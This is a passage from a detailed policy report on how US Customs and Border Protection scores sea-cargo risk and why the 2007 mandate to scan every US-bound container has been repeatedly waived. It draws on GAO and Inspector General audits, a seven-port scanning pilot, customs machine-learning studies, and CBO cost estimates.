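If CBP images about 260,000 sea containers a year, reaching the last figure would take all of its imaging for almost six years. Random examinations can therefore measure how well the score finds common contraband, but not how well it finds very rare threats. CBP could learn more from each examination by sampling medium-risk shipments more heavily than low-risk ones, as long as its analysts corrected for the difference in sampling rates.

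The estimate also depends on how well officers examine the shipments. If they recognise only half of the drug loads in X-ray images, the random sample will reveal only half of what the score missed. Random examinations also take time that officers could spend on suspicious shipments, although they may deter smugglers.

When a threat is too rare to sample, CBP can test how the software scores invented shipments. GAO had recommended such tests, and by May 2007 CBP had run about 26,000 mock shipments through the system and changed some of the information in it. These tests show whether the rules respond to patterns the testers thought of, but not how often real smugglers use other patterns.

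### Spending part of the budget on exploration

Random examinations can improve a learned model as well as measure it. In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) tested this on DATE, a fraud-detection model that some of them had developed. They had found in a live pilot that changes in trade patterns could ruin DATE's performance, so they compared two ways of using the same inspection budget. In the first, customs inspected only the imports that DATE ranked as most suspicious. In the second, customs used 90 percent of the budget on those imports and 10 percent on *exploration*, meaning inspections made to learn something new. The simplest form of exploration was to choose imports at random.

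The data came from three unnamed African countries, M, N and T, which had inspected nearly all their imports over periods of four to five years, so the researchers knew the outcome even for goods that a selective system would have let through. They replayed the records week by week, simulating a customs service that began by inspecting everything and cut back in weekly steps to 10 percent of imports. After each week, they trained the model only on the goods it had selected for inspection.

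They scored each strategy by the extra duty it recovered, as a share of the most that any choice of the same number of inspections could have recovered. These are the averages for the last 13 weeks:

| Country | Imports in the data | Average fraud rate | Suspicion only | With 10 percent random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.42 million | 1.64 percent | 59.6 percent | 61.5 percent |
| N | 1.93 million | 4.12 percent | 83.2 percent | 84.0 percent |
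| T | 4.17 million | 8.16 percent | 15.6 percent | 56.7 percent |

In countries M and N, exploration made little difference, but it gained at least as much as it lost. In country T, where trade had changed quickly, the performance of the model without exploration collapsed. For one category of goods, a country that supplied little in 2015 was the dominant source a few years later.

In country T, DATE without exploration kept selecting importers it already had data on, so the 410,949 items it chose came from only 1,392 importers. With exploration, random draws reached 8,744 importers, and DATE used what it learned from them to select suspicious items from a much wider group. Of the items that DATE selected only with exploration, 36.4 percent were fraudulent, compared with 5.9 percent of those it selected only without exploration, a rate below the country's average.

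One importer in country T had made 59 declarations over two and a half years, eight of them fraudulent, and none had been inspected in the simulation. A random inspection then caught one fraud, and the model later caught larger ones by the same importer. The model never caught this importer when the simulation included no random inspections.

Kim and colleagues also designed more elaborate kinds of exploration, which favoured declarations that had uncertain predictions, differed from one another, and might bring in a lot of revenue. In country T, the best of these recovered 57.6 percent of the possible revenue, barely more than exploring with random draws. The researchers advised customs services to start with simple exploration. But spending the whole budget on random draws recovered only about 8 to 11 percent.

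The best amount of exploration depends on the country. In one set of tests, country M did best when 1 percent of the budget went to exploration, and country T when 30 percent did. A customs service can't easily know the right share in advance, because the signs of a sudden change in smuggling are in the goods it doesn't inspect. On a shorter, artificial dataset covering one year, exploration slightly reduced revenue, so its benefits may take time to appear.

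It is uncertain how far this applies to CBP's search for weapons and drugs. The simulated exploration in country T covered 41,100 items and found about 2,400 frauds, which gave the model many examples to learn from. If only 1 in 10,000 items had been illegal, the same number of inspections would have found about four. The importers in the records also could not react to the new strategy.

Another way to cope with scarce inspection results is to learn from goods that nobody inspects. *GraphFC* (2023) describes a model that links customs declarations in a network and learns from the many uninspected ones as well as the few with known outcomes. Like DATE, it is designed to find undervalued goods. Such a method can apply what inspectors have learned to similar declarations, but it has little evidence for detecting a new kind of fraud that doesn't resemble anything they have caught before. No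 newer customs study seems to build directly on the exploration experiments, and the 2025 insurance simulations are the closest recent work.

### Missing records and inconsistent waivers

CBP can learn from an examination only if officers record it properly. The DHS Office of Inspector General checked the records for a random sample of 391 high-risk shipments that arrived between October 2006 and March 2008 at seven ports, which together handled about three-quarters of all high-risk shipments. For 57 of the sampled shipments, CBP could not produce adequate records to show that officers had examined the shipment or properly waived the examination.

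The audit's text gives this as 17 percent, but 57 out of 391 is 14.6 percent, which fits the audit's margin of error of 11 to 18 percent. The auditors were fairly lenient. They accepted an X-ray image, a log entry or a note in ATS as proof. They also passed 36 shipments that had been waived without a documented review, because CBP's policy had not required the documentation. Those 36 shipments stayed on board and never entered US commerce.

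A missing record does not prove that nobody examined the shipment. CBP blamed the missing records on corrupted software, images it could not retrieve from proprietary systems, limited storage and officers who did not file the paperwork. Forty-eight of the 57 cases came before May 2007, when CBP changed its policy on reviewing high-risk shipments. That suggests an improvement, although the auditors had not designed the sample to measure one. They also stressed that they had tested the records, not the quality of the examinations.

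The auditors' observations at the ports raised more serious doubts about using inspection results to improve the score. Officers were still using a 1999 guide to finding narcotics, which did not reflect the shift in focus to terrorism after 2001. They decided for themselves how much of a load to unpack instead of following the guide's minimum percentages. The auditors also found inconsistencies and possible errors in what officers entered in ATS. If one officer opens three cartons and another opens 300, "nothing found" is weaker evidence in the first case, but analysts revising the rules may treat the two results alike.

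CBP agreed with all four of the Inspector General's recommendations. It promised a standard waiver form by February 2010, a directive on antiterrorism examinations by April, and new guidance on recording results by July. It was also testing an automatic report of high-risk shipments that officers had held and released without entering a result. The Inspector General immediately accepted that CBP had improved how it documented changes to the rules.

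Waivers remained a problem. In January 2015 GAO reported that the score had marked less than 1 percent of sea shipments as high risk in fiscal years 2009 through 2013, but that CBP did not have accurate data on what happened to them. *Maritime Security* (Grover, 2016), by a GAO director, summarised the findings for two House subcommittees. CBP had examined the vast majority of the high-risk shipments. Its data overstated both the total and the number that officers seemed to have neither examined nor waived, partly because it included shipments never sent to the United States.

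Officers could waive an examination by placing the shipment in a category of standard exceptions or by giving a specific reason why it was not really high risk, such as a false match with a watch list. GAO found that officers applied some of the criteria inconsistently and recorded the wrong reasons for waivers. CBP therefore could not tell whether its officers were using waivers sparingly, as its policy required.

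A review by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2015) found that the Houston seaport generally followed the rules on examinations but could document its waivers and exceptions better. Five years after the first audit, at least one large port still had some of the same paperwork problems. One cause was that CBP had no agency-wide definitions of the standard exceptions, according to HSToday's article on the review, *CBP's Houston Seaport Needs Improved Documentation of High-Risk Shipment Waivers*.

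CBP responded in December 2015 with a new policy that set criteria for exceptions and named types of shipment that could not qualify. It also introduced a new process for recording waivers and sent its targeting units a memorandum on how to apply it. Grover told Congress that these steps would help officers handle waivers correctly and consistently.

### CBP's checks on its own score

CBP planned to calculate the score's true and false positive rates every quarter. It introduced the new weight set in early 2011 but did not calculate these rates for it until the summer of 2012, when it worked out all the quarterly figures at once. Officials told GAO that staff had not been consistently available for the work since the consulting firm's contract ended in July 2011. CBP ran the assessment to prepare for a conference it had already decided to hold on updating the rules, so the results did not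 influence when it revised the score.

CBP had chosen the 2011 version on similarly thin evidence. It narrowed its five candidates to two because these used the new 10+2 data and reflected current information about countries of interest. It then estimated how many shipments each version would mark as high risk, and therefore how much work the ports would have. Workload is a legitimate concern, but a version can create less work by overlooking more threats. CBP could not give GAO any documents showing that the version it chose was more accurate than the other finalist.

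CBP had also not set targets for the two rates, so it had no agreed standard for deciding whether the true positive rate of 6.3 percent was bad enough to require a change. It relied partly on feedback from officers, which GAO considered unsystematic.

DHS accepted both of GAO's recommendations and expected to carry them out by April and September 2013. CBP issued the revised procedure in May 2015. The procedure requires managers to compare any proposed weight set with the existing one before deciding whether to adopt it. It also sets a performance target, and CBP must review the weight set for possible revision if the set misses the target for two quarters in a row. As written, these rules address the faults GAO found. Grover did not disclose the target or say whether the weight set had met it.

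GAO's September 2025 audit of imaging equipment at land ports later found a similar weakness in that programme. Of three key performance measures, CBP reported results only for the share of time its large machines were available for use. It had neither clearly defined nor reported results for the other two. One covers the examination of containers and cargo, and the other is the 100 percent inspection target, which does not define "high risk". DHS agreed to define the measures and report the results. The sea-cargo score does have a threshold, which ATS uses to sort shipments into bands.

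GAO's January 2025 review, the most recent broad review of sea cargo, recommended that DHS continually assess how well its layered approach secures ships and cargo, and DHS agreed. CBP does not appear to have published any newer true or false positive rates for the score. The latest public figures therefore describe a set of weights that CBP introduced in 2011 and has probably revised since.

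## What did Congress require in 2007, and why was it never carried out?

In 2007, Congress required officers to image every container, which would make the accuracy of the risk score matter much less. It gave DHS until July 1, 2012, but DHS has postponed the deadline at least three times. A pilot programme began in October 2007, and by mid-2009 none of the foreign ports in it had managed to scan every container.

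### From conditions to a deadline

Congress first called for full scanning in the SAFE Port Act, which President Bush signed in October 2006. DHS had to test the idea at three foreign ports and then scan all US-bound containers "as soon as possible", but only after the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that the equipment met six conditions. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's June 2008 *Report to Congress on Integrated Scanning System Pilots* reprints this wording. The Act set no date, so a Secretary who thought the equipment failed one condition could wait indefinitely.

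In August 2007 Bush signed the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act, which replaced that provision with the 2007 mandate. The new law fixed a date and turned most of the conditions for starting into grounds for delay, as a comparison with the current U.S. Code shows:

| 2006: full scanning starts once the equipment | 2007: the deadline can move if the equipment |
|---|---|
| Does everything the pilot requires, such as scanning all containers and resolving every alarm | Is not available to buy and install |
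| Has a sufficiently low false alarm rate | Has too high a false alarm rate |
| Can operate at foreign ports | Cannot operate at foreign ports, for example because a port lacks a suitable site |
| Can work with existing systems | Cannot work with existing systems |
| Does not significantly affect trade capacity and the flow of cargo | Will significantly affect trade capacity and the flow of cargo |
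| Alerts officers automatically to questionable cargo | Does not adequately alert officers automatically |

The 2006 Act and the 2007 law use similar lists in opposite ways. Under the 2006 Act, the equipment had to meet all six conditions before full scanning could begin. The 2007 law requires full scanning unless the Secretary certifies to Congress that at least two of the six problems exist, and each certification postpones the requirement for two years. If the Secretary did nothing under the 2006 Act, trade carried on as before, but if the Secretary does nothing now, the law bars almost every container from the country.

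An extension can cover one port or all of them. It takes effect 60 days after the Secretary sends Congress a report that identifies the affected traffic, supports the grounds for the extension with evidence, and explains how DHS will start scanning as early as possible. A year into the extension, the Secretary must tell Congress whether DHS expects to renew it. The law sets no limit on renewals.

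Neither law says who should pay for the scanning, and the 2007 law does not say who should do it. When CBO estimated the cost of the bill, it assumed that foreign ports would pay in order to keep trading with the United States. In the pilot, the US government paid most of the cost.

Congress also set the deadline before it had evidence from the pilot, which opened two months after Bush signed the 2007 law. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British customs service, said in a submission that CBP attached to its report that Britain had agreed to take part because it thought the United States was right to test the idea first. HMRC complained that the new law had turned the trial into a precursor of something the United States would impose "irrespective of the evidence".

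### The pilot at seven ports

DHS, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the State Department announced the pilot, the Secure Freight Initiative, in December 2006. At a typical site, a truck carrying a container drove past a camera that read the container's number, then through a radiation detector and an imaging machine. If the detector raised an alarm, staff used a handheld device to identify the radioactive material, which could be harmless, as in some ceramic tiles. A CBP officer, at the port or in the United States, saw the results on one screen and decided whether to ask the host country to open the container. The process took three to five minutes on average, including the officer's look at the image. A handheld check added five to ten minutes.

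Qasim in Pakistan, Puerto Cortés in Honduras and Southampton in the United Kingdom tried to scan every container. CBP added Hong Kong, Busan in South Korea, Salalah in Oman and Singapore to learn how scanning would work at larger or more complicated ports. The figures below come from GAO's October 2009 audit and combine DHS and DOE spending.

| Port | Scanning period | US-bound containers, fiscal year 2008 | Imaged | Checked for radiation | US spending to June 2009 |
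|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasim | From October 2007 | 29,191 | 86 percent | 85 percent | $7.6 million |
| Puerto Cortés | From October 2007 | 188,438 | 78 percent | 76 percent | $5.4 million |
| Southampton | From October 2007 | 20,687 | 56 percent | 54 percent | $14.2 million |
| Hong Kong | January 2008 to April 2009 | 894,080 | 3 percent | 3 percent | $5.0 million |
| Busan | From March 2009 | 720,582 | 5 percent | 5 percent | $13.0 million |
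| Salalah | Not begun by June 2009 | 55,053 | – | – | $18.5 million |
| Singapore | Cancelled before it began | – | – | – | $3.1 million |

DHS spent another $30 million that it did not assign to any port, for a total of about $97 million. Salalah, the most expensive port, had not begun scanning. The percentages for Busan cover only two months.

The three ports with high scanning rates together shipped 2.4 percent of all US-bound containers, while Hong Kong and Busan shipped 16.6 percent. If all five had kept up their average rates for a full year, they would have imaged about 250,000 containers, or 2.5 percent of the 9.8 million that entered the country in fiscal year 2008. Even that figure overstates what the pilot added because, as CBP officials told GAO, officers in the Container Security Initiative had already judged most of the containers scanned at Hong Kong and Busan to be high risk.

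Pakistan was the most willing host government. It paid for the inspection site at Port Qasim, supplied staff and waived its taxes on the equipment. The State Department did not allow US personnel to be stationed at the port, so CBP officers in the United States watched by live video and read the images, while Pakistani customs officers and local staff hired by the US embassy did the work on site. Spare machines kept scanning going when others broke down in the heat.

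Puerto Cortés handled far more US-bound cargo than the other two. The Honduran government had already bought an older type of imaging machine, and at first its images could not always be matched with the radiation readings. CBP's officers could work only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., six days a week, because of crime on the road between the port and their housing. If a US-bound container set off an ordinary gamma-ray alarm at night, it waited for the next shift. Honduras still wanted to continue, partly because the images helped its own officers look for drugs.

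Southampton had three radiation detectors, a more advanced detector for second checks, and one X-ray machine, the first of its type that the vendor had installed. Engineers had to modify the X-ray portal because British trucks can be nearly a foot taller than American ones, and builders had to plan around a pond of endangered turtles. By March 2008, more than 90,000 containers, most of them not bound for the United States, had passed through the radiation detectors and set off about 1,100 alarms. HMRC had expected innocent alarms from about 6 percent of containers, but the actual rate was well below 2 percent. One alarm came from scrap metal contaminated with cobalt-60, which was unsafe but not a security threat. The trial found no weapons material.

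The larger ports agreed to much less. Hong Kong scanned at one of its nine terminals and Busan at one of its eight, and truck drivers at both could decline to go through the imaging machine. Singapore wanted all the equipment removed after six months, so CBP planned to use mobile machines. The two governments then agreed that the likely disruption outweighed the benefits. Port managers in Salalah had doubts about the project's scope and timetable and about how anyone would judge its success.

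### Why no port scanned everything

The hardest containers to scan were transshipped ones, which arrive on one ship and leave on another. Customs can put scanners at the terminal gates, where containers that come by truck must pass, but transshipped containers never reach the gates. They may spend only a few hours in the port, and taking them to a scanner requires extra crane lifts and truck trips. Port officials told GAO that such containers made up about 50 percent of US-bound traffic at Hong Kong, 87 percent at Singapore and 99 percent at Salalah.

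Southampton's operator would not send transshipped containers back through the gates, so CBP officers checked them with handheld radiation detectors. British customs (HMRC) had a conveniently located X-ray machine, but said that privacy law prevented it from sharing an image with the United States unless there was a specific risk, such as a radiation alarm. The two sides agreed that HMRC would image only the transshipped containers that set off an alarm. This removed much of the reason for taking images, which are meant to reveal dense shielding, because a well-shielded container would not set off an alarm and so would not be imaged.

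There were partial solutions for detecting radiation alone. In Freeport, in the Bahamas, DOE mounted detectors on straddle carriers, the tall vehicles that move containers around a yard, and checked containers while they sat in their stacks. Imaging was the larger obstacle. CBP's acting commissioner testified in April 2009 that no proven technology could scan transshipped containers. Scanners at the gate miss these containers. According to HMRC, customs services consider transshipped cargo riskier than cargo shipped directly, because a change of ship makes it easier to disguise where goods came from.

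Rail cargo caused a similar problem on a smaller scale. Southampton's terminal operator paid about $60 per container to put rail cargo on trucks and drive it through the scanners. Containers that arrived by rail were no longer scanned after that arrangement ended in April 2008.

Machines also broke down. Condensation in rainy weather ruined the particle accelerator in Southampton's only X-ray machine, and replacing it took almost two weeks. Some images were useless because drivers had gone through the scanner too fast. CBP officers in Long Beach showed GAO one that was missing a third of the container. If the risk score or an officer had flagged such a container, CBP would have had to image it again on arrival.

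Drivers and port workers worried about radiation from the imaging machines, and officials at five of the seven ports raised the issue with CBP. The agency held public meetings and handed out safety studies. In Busan, the South Korean government accepted the evidence but the truckers' union did not. Making scans voluntary weakens security because a driver who knows what is in the container can decline.

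Many containers also arrived before CBP had their manifests, since a truck might deliver one several days before its ship sailed. Officers then had to read the image without knowing what the container was supposed to hold, or sometimes whether it was going to the United States. CBP therefore asked terminal operators for the destination and a description of the goods, but European Union rules limited what it could receive.

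Scanning at foreign ports depended on host governments, and their interest faded. HMRC withdrew its officers when the six-month trial ended in April 2008, saying the work kept them from looking for drugs and smuggled cigarettes. Hong Kong officials saw no benefit to their own port's security. They also said CBP's statistics did not show that scanned containers were treated faster in the United States. British exporters had not noticed an advantage either. CBP had told Congress in 2008 that scanned containers did get faster treatment, citing a preliminary analysis in which they faced fewer examinations on arrival.

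CBP concluded that scanning all US-bound containers was possible "on a limited scale", at ports with low volumes, few transshipments, a cooperative government and US funding. According to GAO's figures, however, even the best of those ports did not image 14 percent of containers.

By 2016 every container leaving Qasim for the United States was scanned, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. lawmakers say with new technology, it's time to inspect all inbound containers*. About 65,000 containers came from Qasim in 2015, more than twice as many as in 2008, so full scanning had not driven its trade away. In July 2016 CBP began a similar operation at Aqaba in Jordan. Both ports had small volumes, a high level of threat, government support and space for the equipment. Full scanning of a port's truck traffic is therefore possible, but nobody has shown that it would work at a port like Singapore.

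### Three extensions and a gap in the record

By 2009, DHS was planning to postpone the deadline. CBP had considered deciding on extensions port by port, after surveying each port for about two weeks. One team would have needed more than 23 years to survey the 611 ports that shipped containers to the United States in fiscal year 2008. Selective extensions could also have rewarded ports for doing nothing, since an exempt port would not have to pay for scanners and might take business from a neighbouring port that did. DHS instead decided on a blanket extension because it thought two grounds applied everywhere: scanning would significantly affect the flow of cargo, and the machines did not alert officers automatically.

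| Extension due | What DHS did | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | Secretary Napolitano notified Congress on May 2, 2012 | Effect on trade; lack of suitable space at foreign ports |
| July 2014 | Secretary Johnson notified Congress in May 2014 | Effect on trade; cost and practicality |
| July 2016 | DHS extended the deadline in spring 2016 | Logistics, technology, diplomacy and funding, in officials' public statements |
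| July 2018, 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026 | Not traced | Not traced |

FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans* describes Napolitano's letter, which she sent exactly 60 days before the deadline, the shortest notice the law allows. She kept the earlier reason about trade but replaced the one about automatic alerts with a lack of space.

Two years later, Johnson went further. He wrote that full compliance, even in the long term, was "highly improbable, hugely expensive" and a poor use of public money, according to the American Association of Port Authorities (AAPA). He promised instead to pursue the mandate's aims by scanning more high-risk cargo abroad and improving targeting. SecurityInfoWatch reported that his letter to Senator Carper also cited the effect that the scanners available at the time would have on trade.

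We have not found records of the five renewals due since 2018, but that does not show that DHS let the deadline lapse. Each renewal requires a report to Congress, so the records may appear in the Congressional Record's lists of executive communications. The mandate remains in the edition of the U.S. Code certified in June 2025 and in PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §982*, a commercial copy based on a later release.

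The pilot supports some of the six grounds better than others. Southampton's low alarm rate is evidence against the claim that false alarms are too common. CBP also managed to put scans and targeting data on one screen, which counts against the claim that the systems cannot work together. The evidence on trade is mixed. Southampton handled record volumes during the trial without shipping delays, but Singapore, where most containers change ships, projected longer handling times and never tested that projection.

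The lack of automatic alerts was the best-documented ground. In 2008 CBP said the software for finding suspicious objects in images was immature, and in 2016 Todd Owen, a senior CBP official, told Congress that he had yet to see an X-ray machine that could find them automatically. CBP was still developing such software in 2025. If the software works, DHS will lose this ground, but it could still use the grounds of space and trade to meet the requirement of two.

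### The case for enforcing the mandate

The law's defenders in Congress have argued mainly that DHS never seriously tried to comply. In August 2010, Representatives Bennie Thompson, Edward Markey and Jerrold Nadler gave the department until August 17 to list the obstacles at each port and until September 30 to produce a schedule, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Congressmen Set Aug. 17 Date for DHS to Spell Out Barriers* (2010). In another letter, quoted in Modern Materials Handling's *U.S. Rep. Thompson calls on DHS chief for status update*, Thompson wrote that the department could not tell him how much US-bound cargo it was scanning, and called its "inability to provide this basic data" particularly disappointing.

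Their best evidence is that DHS never carried out a study required by the 2006 Act. The department was supposed to analyse the need for full scanning and the feasibility of expanding it to other ports in the Container Security Initiative. The U.S. Code lists eight things this analysis must cover, including infrastructure, costs, processing speed and equipment reliability. CBP maintained that its June 2008 report met the requirement. GAO disagreed because the report did not analyse what those ports would need to build or the cost of installing and maintaining the systems there. CBP acknowledged that nobody had done that work.

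GAO therefore recommended a feasibility analysis, a full estimate of US costs and a comparison of the costs and benefits of the alternatives, with the results to go to Congress. CBP objected that a cost-benefit study would strain its resources and suggested that CBO do it. GAO replied that CBP knew the ports and dealt with foreign customs services every day. CBP did none of the studies, telling GAO that it had no money for them and that the pilot had shrunk from six ports to one. DHS had cut back the pilot after judging full scanning impractical, a judgement the studies would have tested.

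DHS also turned down an offer of help from terminal operators. In January 2009 four of the world's largest, APM Terminals, PSA International, Hutchison Port Holdings and Dubai Ports World, formed a group to work on the mandate. They offered to buy and run scanning equipment for cargo arriving by truck where foreign governments did not want to do the scanning themselves, and to recover the cost through fees. US officers would still have read the images. The group's representative thought the equipment could be in place at their terminals in about 18 months. CBP rejected the plan because terminal operators want to move containers quickly and might not check the results properly, and because the plan included ports that CBP did not consider a priority. The concern about proper checks is reasonable, but CBP could have tested it at a few terminals. The offer would not have met the mandate in full,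 since it excluded transshipped containers and left the United States to pay at ports with too little traffic for fees to cover the cost.

At a joint House hearing in July 2016, Representative Janice Hahn, whose district included the Port of Long Beach, argued that suitable technology already existed and that DHS's attitude was holding it back, because companies would not invest in better scanners while their main customer insisted that full scanning could not work. Two years earlier, she had introduced a bill to fund a demonstration at two ports. Representative Norma Torres supported her, and Thompson called the department's excuses "simply unacceptable".

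Owen replied that officers still had to study every image, and that CBP had only ten imaging machines for the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach together. Passport Systems was then building a scanner in Boston designed to detect shielded nuclear material automatically, a capability Owen said he had never seen. But it could handle only about 20 containers an hour, while CBP's specification for fixed machines in the pilot had called for at least 75. The company thought driverless vehicles could make it four or five times faster. Representative Duncan Hunter suggested that DHS was making the problem harder than necessary by looking for everything from cocaine to nuclear weapons instead of concentrating on the weapons.

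Supporters can also point out that the law requires an extension report to explain how DHS will start scanning as early as possible. Johnson told Congress that full compliance was improbable even in the long term, which is an argument for repeal rather than for a two-year extension.

### The case against it

DHS mainly objects that scanning every container would take money and staff away from greater dangers. The acting CBP commissioner testified in April 2009 that the threat of a nuclear weapon in a container was remote and that container security should not draw attention away from other kinds of transport. Many members of Congress came to agree. The conference report on the department's fiscal 2010 budget said that "a 100 percent scanning goal is not feasible", at least for the time being, and that even if it were, the cost would be unacceptable. Later estimates put the equipment alone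 at $17 billion or more. GAO replied that DHS could not know how best to use the money until it had compared full scanning with the alternatives.

Foreign governments objected to the mandate on principle as well as over its cost. In May 2008 the European Parliament urged the United States to repeal it. In June the members of the World Customs Organization, which sets international customs standards, endorsed a resolution warning of delays, congestion and harm to world trade. No member voted against it, and the United States abstained. Under the organisation's security standards, which CBP helped to write, customs services should assess risk first and examine what looks dangerous. Foreign officials told GAO that scanning every container would ignore these standards and could weaken security by spreading officers too thinly.

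A customs service can scan everything and still use risk scores to decide which images deserve a longer look, which answers part of this objection. CBP stored the pilot's images with its targeting data so that officers could return to them once the manifest arrived. The point about staff is harder to answer. At three pilot ports, GAO watched officers review scans without any targeting information, and HMRC said that its own and CBP's officers spent most of their time on innocent cargo. The law also favours the objectors in one respect, because it requires DHS to carry out the mandate consistently with the World Customs Organization's framework. Many of the countries that adopted the framework consider that impossible.

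The European Union also complained that the United States had imposed the rule unilaterally on activity outside its territory. The 24-hour rule was imposed the same way, and foreign carriers obey it, but it requires data from carriers, while the mandate requires another country's land, workers and customs officers. Poorer countries worried more specifically that small ports would lose direct trade with the United States, because their cargo would have to travel through a larger port with scanners. Officials at the World Bank and the World Customs Organization expected this to happen. Five developing countries submitted a paper opposing the mandate in June 2009.

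Other countries might also retaliate by requiring the United States to scan its exports to them. A University of Le Havre study for the World Customs Organization identified such reciprocal demands as one of the two main concerns about the mandate, along with the technical difficulties, Biesecker reported in Defense Daily. The European Commission and Honduras both told GAO that they might impose this requirement. CBP officials said that they often could not tell where an outbound container was going, so a demand from a few countries might force them to scan all exports. Scanning exports could take staff away from checking imports.

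Full scanning could also damage the programmes that CBP already had. Three of the six CTPAT members that GAO interviewed said there would be less reason to belong if CBP scanned everyone's cargo. CBP disagreed and did not think membership would fall. Officials in Singapore and South Korea said that the United States could have either the Container Security Initiative or full scanning at their ports, but not both. At Southampton, CBP officers found it harder to get suspicious containers opened after their British colleagues left.

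The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, opposed the mandate from early on. Carafano (2008), in *Scanning for Common Sense*, questioned it the day after DHS officials briefed a Senate subcommittee on the pilot. The foundation's *Disaster of 100 Percent Maritime Cargo Scanning Not Lost on Napolitano* proposes the 10+2 rule as "an ideal alternative". The article is right that the rule requires no new equipment from shippers, but it goes too far in saying the rule lets CBP know what is in a container before it arrives, since a filing contains only what the importer chooses to declare.

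HMRC questioned whether the mandate would achieve its purpose, and the mandate's supporters have not really answered that doubt. Containers can sit in a terminal for days after a scan at the gate, and criminals often put contraband into a legitimate container after customs has checked it. A scan at the gate does not stop this. It would still make an attack harder, because the attacker would need access to the terminal, but it would not ensure that every container arrives safe, which is what the law is supposed to guarantee.

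### What the mandate does while DHS waives it

The mandate has given its supporters some leverage. DHS's nuclear detection office asked industry in 2016 how it could scan more cargo abroad and received about 30 responses. More than 100 trade associations complained to Johnson that the department was looking for "quick wins" and urged him to ask Congress for repeal. The operation at Aqaba began that July. It is hard to say how much of this DHS would have done without the mandate. The results were small, and Owen put overseas examinations at about 104,000 a year, or 1 percent of containers.

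DHS's own compromise also achieved little. In 2009 Napolitano considered options ranging from scanning at 70 ports, which shipped more than 90 percent of US-bound containers, to seeking repeal. She chose full scanning at a limited number of high-risk ports. Seven years later, FreightWaves listed only two such ports, Qasim and Aqaba.

Repeal would require members of Congress to vote against scanning for nuclear weapons, and a waiver spares them that vote. Members proposed bills to delay the deadline by three years, to accept one kind of scan instead of two, or to drop the mandate if DHS certified its existing programmes, but none became law before the first extension. AAPA, whose members run ports, predicted in 2014 that DHS would keep postponing the deadline every two years. In October 2018 Congress added a duty to seek proposals for new scanning technology at least every five years, but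 for ports in the United States. Congress has since also ordered more imaging at land crossings, and in a June letter, Senator Hassan's office (2026) complained that CBP has been slow to deploy the equipment.

The scanning law hindered American diplomacy even though the United States was not enforcing it and had no plan to. State Department officials told GAO in 2009 that they struggled to make progress on American farm exports and chemical regulation because foreign governments kept bringing up the law.

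Uncertainty may even have discouraged the scanning that Congress wanted. The law tells DHS to set technical standards for the equipment, and European terminal operators told GAO that they did not want to buy scanners before those standards existed, in case DHS later rejected the machines. They held off as the deadline approached, with no decision on who would pay.

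## What would scanning every container cost in money and delay?

CBP never did the cost-benefit study that GAO recommended in 2009, so the fullest official figures come from CBO's 2016 study. CBO compared two ways of meeting the mandate at foreign ports with three ways of imaging more containers at US ports. The costs below are in 2015 dollars, cover ten years, and are based on traffic growth of 2.5 percent a year.

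| Policy | Where CBP or its partners image | Share of containers imaged | Ten-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in 2016 | US ports | About 5 percent | $1.3 billion |
| Option 1 | 453 foreign ports in 130 countries | 100 percent | $22 billion to $32 billion |
| Option 2 | The 121 busiest of those ports | 100 percent | $12 billion to $22 billion |
| Option 3 | US ports | About 10 percent | $1 billion to $2 billion more than in 2016 |
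| Option 4 | All 74 US ports that receive containers from abroad | 100 percent | $4 billion to $8 billion more |
| Option 5 | The 32 busiest US ports | 99.7 percent | $4 billion to $7 billion more |

The high end of each range assumes the procedures and equipment of 2016. The low end assumes faster procedures or new technology that CBP could have introduced within several years.

Option 1 would cost $150 to $220 per container. If the US government paid, CBP's total budget would have to grow by 17 to 25 percent, unless the agency cut other work. The government could also charge shippers a fee to cover the cost.

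US consumer prices have risen by more than a third since 2015, so Option 1 would now cost roughly $30 billion to $43 billion. However, traffic has grown more slowly than CBO assumed. Growth of 2.5 percent a year would have raised traffic from 12 million containers in 2016 to about 15 million by 2025, but the actual number was closer to 13 million.

There seems to be no official estimate for sea containers newer than CBO's 2016 study, which in March 2026 was still in *Homeland Security*, CBO's list of its reports on the subject. CBO (2020) estimated the cost of a bill on scanning every vehicle at the land borders, but it left out the cost of the scanners because the bill required only a plan.

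### Why cost does not rise in proportion

Option 4 would bring the total cost of imaging at US ports to between $5.3 billion and $9.3 billion, roughly four to seven times the $1.3 billion for 2016 practice, and would produce twenty times as many images. CBO's figures imply about 147 million containers over the ten years, so the cost per image would fall from about $180 to between $36 and $63.

The main reason is probably that a scanner costs much the same whether it is busy or idle. A fixed machine working at the 75 containers an hour that CBP specified in its pilot, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, could image 150,000 containers a year. Four machines could have taken all 600,000 images that CBP took in a year at the 5 percent rate. CBP needs many more than four because its ports are far apart, and most of those machines must spend much of the day idle. Selecting containers also takes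 work, because somebody has to find each one in the yard and bring it to the scanner. That work is unnecessary if every container passes through a scanner on its way out.

Option 3 would not lower the cost per image. It would double the number of images, adding about 7 million over ten years at $140 to $270 each, about what CBP already paid. The figures are rounded, but they suggest that images become cheap only when CBP scans nearly every container.

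Small ports have the opposite effect. The 332 foreign ports that Option 2 leaves out load only 3 percent of US-bound containers, but equipping them accounts for the $10 billion difference between Options 1 and 2, or more than $2,000 for each container they ship. Option 2 avoids this expense by making shippers send those containers through a larger port. Poorer countries feared the mandate would reroute their trade in this way.

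Imaging containers at US ports is cheaper than imaging them abroad, largely because there are fewer ports to equip. It also doesn't require the consent of more than 100 countries and hundreds of port operators. CBO's estimates leave out the difficulty of getting that consent.

But containers would then be scanned after the voyage, which is early enough to stop a bomb bound for Chicago but too late to stop one timed to explode in the harbour. The extra money for scanning at foreign ports therefore mainly buys protection against an attack on the US port itself.

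### Simulating two large terminals

*Estimating the Operational Impact of Container Inspections at International Ports* (Bakshi, Flynn and Gans, 2011) tested whether scanning would bring ports to a standstill, which would matter far more than the costs CBO estimated. It used records of more than 900,000 container movements in one month of autumn 2006 at two of the world's largest container terminals, labeled A and B. About 13 percent of Terminal A's traffic and 31 percent of Terminal B's was bound for the United States.

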